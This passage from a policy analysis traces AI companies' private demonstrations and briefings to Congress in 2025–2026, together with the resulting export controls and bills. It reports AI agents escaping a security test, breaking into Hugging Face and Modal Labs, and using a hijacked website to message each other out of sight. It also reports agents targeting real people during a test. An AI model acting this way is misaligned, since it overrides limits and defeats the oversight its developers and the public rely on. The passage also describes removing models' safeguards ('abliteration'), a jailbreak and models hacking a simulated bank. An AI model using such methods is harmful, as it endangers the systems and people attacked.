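Few senators objected to any of this. Fortune described them as largely friendly and deferential, and Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI*, saw little pushback over Altman's changed position. Schatz doubted that anyone, even among Democrats, was proposing European-style approval. Cruz said that California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", and no witness corrected him, although the legislature had passed the bill and the governor had vetoed it. Ed Markey of Massachusetts was the main exception. He criticised Altman for recently saying that the government should respond to privacy problems as they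 emerged instead of regulating first, and argued that people were already losing out on mortgages and jobs because of biased algorithms.

Altman was still giving senators more alarming forecasts in private. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, recalled that when they met in his office in 2024, Altman told him AI could affect more than 70% of jobs and cause major social disruption. In the transcript, Peters says the jobs could be "limited", which may be a mishearing of "eliminated". Altman did not dispute the figure. He said the change could be fast and the best preparation was to put tools in people's hands early. He had made the same case for iterative deployment in 2023. At least three other senators at the hearing, Ted Budd, Jacky Rosen and John Fetterman, said they had met or talked to him beforehand, Rosen the day before. None of them described a product demonstration.

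### Why OpenAI's position changed

The reason Altman gave Schatz was that, as he had "learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that policy could go too far. His best example was Europe, where the approval process often forced OpenAI to launch new products late. Such delays hurt users and the company. But Altman had known in 2023 that licensing would delay products, and the delays are not evidence that the dangers he described then had become smaller.

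Competition with China was the explanation best suited to the hearing. Altman said that American models were the best in the world but not ahead by "a huge amount of time", in which case a long approval process could erase that lead. He gave less support to the idea that DeepSeek had changed the situation, calling it "not a huge deal" when Cruz asked how important DeepSeek was.

OpenAI also had more to lose from regulation than before. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and Stargate depended on permits, electricity and government goodwill. Altman partly acknowledged this when he told Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that he was "talking my book a little bit" in stressing how much it mattered for American companies to win on products.

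Before Trump's inauguration, Altman told him in a 25-minute phone call that the industry would achieve artificial general intelligence during his presidency, according to The Japan Times (2025), which says Altman was appealing to Trump's love of a big story and a big deal. *Sam Altman credits Trump for 'vibe shift' in Silicon Valley* (Nolan, 2025) reported that by February Altman was publicly welcoming the change in relations between the technology industry and Washington. The same month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vance also suggested companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

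Altman did not ask for licences in 2025. Doing so would have annoyed the White House and the committee chair, so it would have been much better evidence of sincerity than his 2023 request, which was popular.

The change began before Trump was elected and months before DeepSeek released R1. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Altman asked for data centres and export controls. The new administration probably made it easier for Altman to be blunt about a position the company had been moving towards for at least half a year.

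## Anthropic's Mythos demonstrations to a House committee, spring 2026

The products Altman showed legislators were already on sale or soon would be. In spring 2026, Anthropic showed members of Congress a model it was withholding from the public because of the model's capabilities.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had turned out to be unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) and writing exploits (programs that use them). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to take complete control of a machine. The programs'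 maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's greatest concern from its own tests was Mythos's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and link them from start to finish.

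### Briefings for committee staff in April

The House Homeland Security Committee oversees the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency that protects critical infrastructure, such as water and power, from hackers. On Thursday 23 April, Anthropic and OpenAI briefed the committee's staff in separate classified sessions, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI had its own hacking-capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it was releasing in tiers instead of withholding it.

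A committee aide told Axios that the sessions covered risks to infrastructure and a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Nobody reported that either company ran a model, so these were briefings rather than demonstrations. They were also fairly routine. OpenAI said it briefed the White House and several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic called its session part of its ongoing engagement with Congress.

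Classification makes it harder for aides to get a second opinion, because they can discuss what the company said only with people who have a security clearance. Some secrecy about unfixed flaws is reasonable, and Anthropic was withholding the details of many such flaws from the public for the same reason. But classification leaves staff even more dependent on the developer than an ordinary closed meeting would.

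### The live demonstration of 13 May

Members of the committee saw Mythos in a closed briefing on Wednesday 13 May. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a report in The Hill that Logan Graham and Josh Tilstra led the session for Anthropic. Tilstra worked on national security policy. Graham ran the Frontier Red Team, which studies what attackers could do with Anthropic's models. With many colleagues, he co-wrote the company's technical account of the model, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). He had also testified publicly in December 2025 at a hearing that one of the committee's subcommittees helped convene. Graham therefore knew Mythos well, but he was presenting his own team's findings.

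An aide who attended told Government Executive (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*) that this was one of the first live demonstrations of Mythos to Congress. The aide said it showed members how AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". A second anonymous person called the session "productive". Almost everything reporters published about the demonstration that week came from these two people, and neither described the software Mythos examined, how long the model took, or whether it ever failed.

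Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the committee's senior Democrat, missed the demonstration, as did Andy Ogles of Tennessee and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the senior Republican and Democrat on its cybersecurity subcommittee. Ramirez's staff were going to brief her afterwards. Committee Democrats asked Anthropic for a separate classified briefing, and Ogles planned a hearing.

Senator Mark Warner, by then vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA), briefed him and the committee's chair, Senator Tom Cotton, on Mythos. The NSA reportedly had Mythos already, so the senators could hear about the unreleased model from a user with no commercial interest in it.

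### The bank

At a Punchbowl News event in late June, Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, described a Mythos demonstration. His remarks appear in the committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026). He said Anthropic had told the model to "find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts", and that it "went and did it". He said Mythos could also find and fix the vulnerability, and that it did so.

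This is the most dramatic result reported from a private demonstration, and one of the least detailed. Garbarino did not date the demonstration. The committee's background notes to his remarks mention a live demonstration "last month", which fits 13 May, so he was probably describing that session. But nobody who talked to reporters in May mentioned a bank, and no published account establishes which demonstration he meant.

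The published accounts also do not make clear whether the bank was real. It was almost certainly a simulation, or a system whose owner had agreed to the test, because stealing from a real bank's customers would have been a crime. The company had used a replica before. In July 2025, Kevin Troy of the Frontier Red Team presented an attack modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax to a House roundtable. Citizen Portal's *Anthropic shows simulated Equifax-style cyberattack to illustrate AI dual‑use risks* (2025), a machine-written summary of the meeting, reports that Anthropic and researchers from Carnegie Mellon University had built a copy of Equifax's network.

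A simulated bank can be almost as hard to rob as a real one, or much easier. Real banks employ people to watch for intruders, use software that blocks unusual transfers, and can sometimes reverse a payment. The replica's builders decide how many of these defences to include, whether to plant a flaw, and how much to tell the model about where to look. Without those details, it is unclear from Garbarino's story whether the feat was remarkable or fairly easy.

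Members at the 2025 roundtable received much more detail. Asked how long the attack took, Troy said that the video was sped up and that the real run had lasted "well under an hour" and cost about ten cents. He also said that Claude could not carry out the attack "out of the box" and needed a set of tools that had taken considerable research to build and that the public could not easily use. Anyone can check the summary against the recording of that meeting. If members asked similar questions about the bank in 2026, the answers have not become public.

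### NCITE's session with unguarded models

On 22 April, three weeks before the Mythos demonstration, the committee invited all House members to a closed session presented by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE). NCITE is a research centre, funded by the Department of Homeland Security, that studies how terrorists adopt new technology. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's report of the session.

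The members put questions to American and foreign models, whose names the presenters concealed. The models no longer had safeguards. NCITE calls such models "abliterated", meaning that someone has disabled the mechanism that makes them refuse. This generally requires a copy of the model, so people can do it to models that developers publish for download, but not to Mythos unless they steal it.

NCITE also showed reporters how an ordinary model and an abliterated one responded when its researchers asked for help planning an attack on a public celebration. The ordinary model refused and the abliterated one complied. Such comparisons help show what the safeguards do, but few company demonstrations have included one.

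The session still had weaknesses. Members could not try the same models afterwards because they did not know which ones they had seen. Several were struck by how quickly and fully the models answered, but a quick answer to a question about violence is not necessarily useful. None of the reports mentions an expert judging the answers or anyone comparing them with search engine results.

NCITE had no model to sell, although a centre that studies terrorism benefits when Congress worries about terrorism. Its comparison still made the AI companies look good, because it listed Claude and ChatGPT among the models with built-in protections. People also get around those protections. Politico noted that Beijing-backed hackers had tried to use Claude in a hacking campaign the year before. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told Ogles's subcommittee in June that criminals advertise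 ways around safeguards for as little as $99 a month, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026).

A legislator might draw different policy lessons from NCITE and Anthropic. Anyone can already download models like the ones NCITE used, so Congress cannot stop criminals from using them by controlling access. Congress could instead help likely targets protect themselves, or restrict what developers publish in future. One company still controlled access to Mythos, so Congress could ask who should have it, and when.

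### The misattributed kidnapping example

At least one news outlet mixed up the two sessions. During NCITE's session, Garbarino asked a model how someone would kidnap a member of Congress. He told reporters the same day that the answer came "in under three seconds". When he repeated the example at the June event, Punchbowl reported that "one unspecified model" had produced a plan in 30 seconds. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) then quoted Punchbowl's sentence as proof that Anthropic had demonstrated "far more nefarious uses" of Mythos than emptying bank accounts.

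Punchbowl's sentence doesn't support that. Garbarino had told the story in April, after a session run by NCITE and three weeks before Anthropic's demonstration. By the end of June, the answer in the story took ten times as long and was attributed to Anthropic. The error also reversed NCITE's finding. Its researchers had listed Claude among the models with safeguards against such requests, but Raw Story reported that Anthropic's newest model would plan a kidnapping.

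This could have happened without bad faith. NCITE concealed the model's name, so Garbarino may never have known it, and Raw Story's writer seems to have assumed that the model came from the one AI company in the story. The News International's *It's scary* (2026) added a smaller embellishment, that Garbarino "emerged visibly shaken" from the Mythos demonstration. Its quotations come from the Punchbowl interview, about six weeks after the May session, and none of the reports from May describes how he looked.

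Any reader with a transcript could have quickly caught the mistake about the kidnapping. The bank story comes from the same interview and also calls for caution, since either Garbarino misremembered one detail by a factor of ten or Punchbowl misstated it when paraphrasing him.

### The danger as a reason for access

In its April announcement, Anthropic warned that the consequences could be "severe" if capabilities like those of Mythos spread to people who would misuse them. It also wrote that the same capabilities make such models "invaluable" for finding and fixing flaws. Both statements are true, as they are of many security tools, so a frightening demonstration also advertises the product. The more damage the audience sees the model do, the more they want their own side to have it. In May, Anthropic decided who got access.

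Fierce Network's *Is Anthropic's Mythos a cybersecurity breakthrough, or just 'criti-hype'?* makes the same argument about Mythos that Brian Merchant made about OpenAI's warnings in 2023, with the joke that if a technology is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, a customer might as well license it.

The committee aide who attended in May said the session had "reinforced the urgency" of letting federal agencies use the most advanced American models to find and patch vulnerabilities. In June, Garbarino said "We need access to these frontier models" and argued that the government could not defend itself at human speed against attacks at computer speed.

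Garbarino already held a similar view before the May session. In April he told Axios that the government should be prepared to "securely harness AI for its defensive capabilities". The demonstration probably gave him a vivid example to support that view, which is how Hall and Deardorff would expect lobbying to work on an ally.

Access would also bring Anthropic revenue. The company offered Project Glasswing's participants up to $100 million in free use. After that, it would charge $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. A job of 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at list prices, and a large agency would have many such jobs.

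There was still a good case for access. In April the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos. But the Federal Reserve had no access to the model for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report carried by ChinaTechNews. It could not examine the model it was warning banks about, while some institutions with access were already repairing their systems.

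But other proposed remedies did not depend on a federal agency getting Mythos. At the subcommittee's public hearing in June, Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, said that many state and local networks had basic vulnerabilities. He wanted software makers to sell safer products, partly by using frontier models themselves, and he wanted Congress to give states more resources. Joyce asked for cybersecurity grants.

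The hearing was more open than the May session, but the companies were again well represented. Apart from Joyce and Cable, the witnesses were Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. The committee's summary of the hearing quotes every witness except Guariglia.

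Ogles opened that hearing by calling such models a defensive advantage in the right hands and "a weapon" in the wrong ones. He had missed Anthropic's demonstration, so a member could evidently share the company's view of the technology without seeing it demonstrated. He also said the subcommittee would examine how CISA used early access to models to give infrastructure operators practical help.

Garbarino was less sure what Congress should do. "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is", he told Punchbowl, and he guessed that 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was going on. He did want government involvement in testing, guardrails, and preemption of state laws, and he opposed slowing AI down.

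Anthropic's warning seems to have been more than a sales pitch, because the company gave up general sales of its best model, a more expensive way to show concern than Altman's request for licences in 2023. Scarcity did have commercial value, since Government Executive reported that infrastructure operators were "vying for access". In October 2026 Anthropic loosened the restrictions by opening a wider programme through which qualifying security professionals could apply to use its later Mythos models.

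### China, chips and the Pentagon

The members discussed much more than hacking on 13 May, including preventing China from getting advanced chips. President Trump was meeting Xi Jinping that week, and CyberScoop's second source said members of both parties were focused on keeping America's advantage in AI, which "basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power".

The subject suited Anthropic, whoever raised it. The company had written in April that Mythos was another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026). Restrictions on chips may well protect national security, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The committee aide worried about a lead that adversaries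 could "copy, steal, or rapidly commoditize". Cheap copies of American models would hurt Anthropic's business whether or not they made the country less safe.

Members also asked whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was affecting other agencies. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it resisted pressure to let the department use Claude in ways the company opposed, and the two sides were in a legal fight over the label. CISA reportedly did not have full access to Mythos, although the NSA did, and the Pentagon said it was using Mythos to find vulnerabilities despite having blacklisted the company.

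Less than a year earlier, at the Equifax roundtable, Troy had presented the Pentagon as an Anthropic customer, mentioning a Defense Department award worth up to $200 million and a version of Claude for classified work. By May 2026 Anthropic had an obvious interest in convincing Congress that federal agencies would be worse off without its products. No report suggests that it asked the committee to intervene, but a member who thought CISA urgently needed Mythos would have had a reason to want the dispute to end.

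The session also covered safeguards for future models and what tools like Mythos meant for state and local governments and for poorly funded services such as water systems.

### The charge of hype

On 1 July the Washington Examiner quoted an unnamed industry security expert who had used Mythos through Project Glasswing. He called some of the public statements about the model "exaggerated" and said it was wrong to suggest that someone could send it to hack critical systems with a single command. He described it as "just a model that can do coding tasks better than the previous generation models".

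He had used Mythos himself, which gives his opinion some weight. But he also worried that Project Glasswing would become a standard for the whole sector and put regulated companies at a disadvantage, so he had a reason to play down the danger. His description of Mythos as a better coding model is hardly a rebuttal, because Anthropic had attributed the model's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning.

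David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had gone further in April and accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", Entrepreneur reported. By Carpenter and Moss's definition the accusation was premature, because there was no regulation yet for Anthropic to turn to its advantage. The warnings were also risky for the company. In June the government temporarily barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newer models, including a successor to Mythos Preview, because it feared the models' hacking abilities.

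Newport collected some sceptics' more technical objections in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. Philo Groves pointed out that a widely reported attack on the Firefox browser worked only with certain common security features switched off, and built on flaws that an earlier Claude model had found. This is a fair objection to how people described the attack, and Garbarino's story about the bank lacks this kind of detail.

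The head of Hugging Face, which hosts models for public download, reported that small, cheap models had recovered much of Mythos's analysis of the vulnerabilities Anthropic publicised. But those models started from flaws that Mythos had already found, and recognising a flaw when shown it is much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. If cheap public models could do most of what Mythos did, Anthropic's product would be less special, but the danger would be greater because anyone could have those models.

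Anthropic replied to the Examiner that Project Glasswing was buying time for repairs. The company said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 of the most serious vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 problems in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

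Mozilla's figure is the stronger evidence, because a software maker has little reason to fix nonexistent flaws. It supports the claim that Mythos is good at finding weaknesses. An agency deciding whether to buy access would also want to know how many false alarms Mythos raises and how much staff time the repairs take. The figure does not establish whether Mythos could break into a defended system, which the expert doubted.

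### Independent tests of Mythos

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested how well Mythos could attack systems. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April, covers two kinds of test. One is "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

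The other kind of test was closer to what Garbarino described. AISI had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

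The security expert's doubt about hacking with a single command therefore needs qualifying. Once AISI had directed Mythos and connected it to the network, the model could carry out a long attack by itself. But no one was defending AISI's networks, and Mythos was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported this uncertainty as a finding that Mythos "can't reliably" attack hardened networks, though AISI had not tested it on any.

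The missing defenders also affect what a 30% success rate means. A criminal who can keep trying needs only one success, but the first failed attempt on a well-monitored network might alert the defenders and make later ones much harder. A large bank probably has such monitoring, while a small water company may not.

A newer version of Mythos Preview soon did better in AISI's tests. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, the same as the first Mythos version AISI tested.

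Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. The result on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, makes luck a less likely explanation.

The two versions also help explain why well-informed people disagreed about Mythos. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some of the benchmark results came from an early version very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. Project Glasswing's participants had a much stronger version from April. Epoch wrote that people who saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 were not necessarily wrong, because they were talking about the early version. That cannot explain the view of the Examiner's source, who had access through Project Glasswing.

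The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how quickly the length of hacking tasks that models can complete alone is growing. In November 2025 the institute had put the doubling time at eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 it put it at 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend, though the institute could not tell whether a faster one had begun. Anthropic's claim that others would soon have similar capabilities was therefore well founded, and OpenAI was already close.

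The tests support Anthropic's central claim that Mythos was a real advance and dangerous to poorly protected systems, but not the broadest reading of Garbarino's story, that the model could rob any bank on request. Later evidence made the danger harder to dismiss. In August, a letter from Rep. Casar's office cited AISI's disclosure that agents running on Mythos 5, a later model, had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test.

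AISI published its April results about a month before the committee's demonstration on 13 May, and newer results that same day. Members could therefore have compared what they saw with a success rate from testers who had no stake in selling Mythos. Guests at Altman's GPT-4 breakfast in 2023 could not make that comparison. None of the people who described the Mythos session to reporters said that anyone had brought up AISI's figures.

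## OpenAI's Astra previews and the federal bills of 2026

Three weeks after the House Homeland Security Committee watched a demonstration of Mythos, Sam Altman urged lawmakers in Washington to spend more on testing AI models at the Commerce Department and to add government scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also urged them not to require companies to get federal approval before releasing a model. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) relied on unnamed people who knew his message.

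Altman had already called a heavy-handed approval process "disastrous" in 2025. In June 2026 he was also defending existing policy. President Trump had just signed an executive order asking companies to give the government their models for up to 30 days of testing before full release. The process was voluntary, and the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). If Congress had left that arrangement alone, that would have been weak evidence that Altman had persuaded anyone, because the president wanted the same thing.

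The two requests are connected. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for AI governance, pointed out that a testing requirement is effective only if the government's testers can keep pace with every release. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and each test takes 30 days. One team would fall further behind every year with 600 days of testing to do, while two teams could just about keep up. Altman could therefore fairly object that an approval rule without more scientists would cause long delays, but that objection would be much weaker once the government had those scientists. Without the power to block a release, they would have to rely on the company to act when they found something dangerous.

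On 4 June, during the same visit, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far. But he argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that the bill would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

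### The export controls of June

Ten days after Trump's order ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department imposed something close to licensing on one company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, which he did that day. On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes.

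A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, followed just after 5 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no effective way to check users' nationality, and the rule also covered its own foreign employees. By 10 p.m. the company had taken both models offline for everyone.

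Jassy's phone call, which involved no legislator, affected regulation faster than any private demonstration to legislators has. It seems unlikely to have been an attack on a competitor, since Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Jassy told Bessent that he worried about every frontier developer's models. The call was probably more the trigger than the cause, because the NSA had already been pushing for emergency export controls and officials were unhappy about how many organisations Anthropic had let use Mythos.

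Anthropic objected that it made no sense to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users over one "narrow potential jailbreak", and that the same standard would halt almost every new model from every developer. The second point is strong, because many security experts believe people can get around any current model's safeguards and nobody knows how to prevent it. Officials replied that this jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic had helped the officials' case by repeatedly saying that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release.

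Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the controls were on "very shaky legal ground", because Lutnick relied on powers that Congress had not designed for AI systems used over the internet. The controls were temporary. OpenAI never faced a public order like this one, but it significantly changed its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request before releasing them, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). By July, both leading developers had learned that the government could delay a model without a licensing law.

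### OpenAI's agents escape a test

On 21 July, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global public affairs, said in Washington that Altman would brief the administration and lawmakers the following week on a new family of models. Lehane promised "some really interesting capabilities", particularly for "work and scaling work".

On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped from a security test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) refers to one agent, while an article on the website of Ted Lieu, who had co-hosted Altman's 2023 dinner, says two models escaped. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs, which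 provides computing infrastructure for AI.

In 2023, Altman told senators that a model should have to pass tests for whether it could escape its developer's control. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped during a test the company was running.

### The July meetings with senators

On 29 July, Altman met senators including Bernie Moreno and Jon Husted, both Ohio Republicans, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat. He also planned to see Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. The American Bazaar described the visit as an effort to preview OpenAI's next model and reassure Washington about the security lapse.

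"Preview" is as ambiguous here as it was when The New York Times used it for Altman's GPT-4 breakfast in 2023. No report of the meetings mentions anyone running a model or any senator describing what one did, so as far as anyone has established, they were briefings on an unreleased model. The model was presumably GPT-6 Astra, which the senators could not try until OpenAI released it on 3 September, five weeks after the meetings.

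More is known about what OpenAI planned to tell the Trump administration that week. Constantin (2026), in *What OpenAI will show the White House this week*, drew on an Axios report that Altman would promote "teams of agentic AI", meaning many agents that coordinate their work. The centrepiece was a result from May, when an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. This 1946 conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

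The proof is better evidence than a company usually brings to a sales pitch, because outside mathematicians could verify it, and did, without having the model or trusting OpenAI. The task OpenAI chose for its 2025 demonstration, an imaginary nomination of Einstein as energy secretary, can't be checked this way. But the proof doesn't indicate how many other problems the model failed to solve, or whether it will stay inside a test environment.

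The promotion and the incident concerned much the same ability. Employers value an agent that can pursue a goal for a long time, work around obstacles and use other computer systems with little supervision. Those same abilities make an agent dangerous if it treats the limits of a test as another obstacle. A senator who heard the promotion but not about the incident would have lacked much of the information needed to judge the product.

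Altman said that he had discussed the escape with the senators "a little bit" on 29 July, but that it was not the focus and that OpenAI had been holding many other meetings about it. Warner had already spoken to OpenAI employees. The short discussion indicates that Altman had come mainly to talk about other things, but it does not mean that OpenAI was hiding the incident from Congress.

OpenAI's disclosures were less complete than they seemed in July. On 4 September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also broken into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI executives had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps". It is unclear whether they knew by the time Altman met the senators. Irwin also reported that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, which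 had left some OpenAI employees "deeply concerned". No account of the July meetings mentions monitoring.

Altman had opposed mandatory approval in June, but by late July he was asking the administration to approve the new model quickly. These positions did not quite contradict each other, because the process was still formally voluntary, although a developer would have been foolish to ignore it after the export controls.

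Lehane also wanted a single national standard, and said the release of a strong Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, showed the need for one. If Congress did not act, OpenAI would pursue "reverse federalism", persuading states to pass matching laws one by one. OpenAI and Anthropic were both backing a Massachusetts proposal that would require the biggest developers to do more to identify catastrophic risks. OpenAI's support for state laws was a change from 2024, when it opposed California's SB 1047 partly because state laws would form a patchwork. Matching laws would avoid that problem, and a company that helped write the first one would also influence the others.

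Two of the three senators named in reports of the 29 July meetings represent Ohio, where SoftBank's energy division was building a ten-gigawatt data centre linked to OpenAI on federal land. Nobody reported that Altman discussed the data centre with them, but a senator whose state expects such an investment has a reason to want OpenAI to prosper, regardless of what its next model can do.

### The kill switch bill

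On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill generally covers AI systems whose developers spent more than $100 million on computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It would require these companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely.

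The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. It could slow a model down, limit access to it or suspend it before resorting to a full shutdown. Companies would also have to report certain incidents and keep the records investigators need.

A company that defied a shutdown order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so each day of defiance could cost it about two weeks' revenue. The fine would be weakest against the largest companies, which are the most likely to have the most dangerous models. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep a profitable model running for some time.

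Lieu said that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that powerful systems could "go rogue". He cited OpenAI's incident and the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models as reasons for the bill, but did not cite anything a company had shown him privately. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also backed a kill switch for rogue models in October.

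### The independent audit bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. They had developed it as part of the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). OpenAI's incident therefore drew attention to the idea of independent audits but did not produce it. In Kingdon's terms, the sponsors already had a solution when the policy window opened.

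The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that increase with a developer's size. All frontier developers, those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, would have to publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside verifier to assess its safety measures continuously. A new under secretary of commerce would license these verifiers.

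If the verifier found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. The developer could challenge the order before an administrative judge and in court. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable, material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain weapons, harmful conduct without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

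OpenAI's escape would have counted as a loss of control, which developers would have to report. It is less clear whether it would have justified a suspension. None of the summer's known incidents seems to have caused damage near $1 billion, but the test is what harm could foreseeably follow, and an agent that has broken into one company could do far more harm at another.

The bill would also have verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing the two is sensible in principle, but it would give developers' promotion of their models' capabilities a role in the safety assessment. A developer that convinced a verifier that its model would cure diseases could justify more risk to the public than a developer whose model wrote advertisements.

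Before OpenAI's disclosure, Warner had already proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing before release. He said the incident was "precisely why" the country needed secure testing with government involvement. The NSA could give legislators an independent second opinion, though an intelligence agency would probably not publish much of it.

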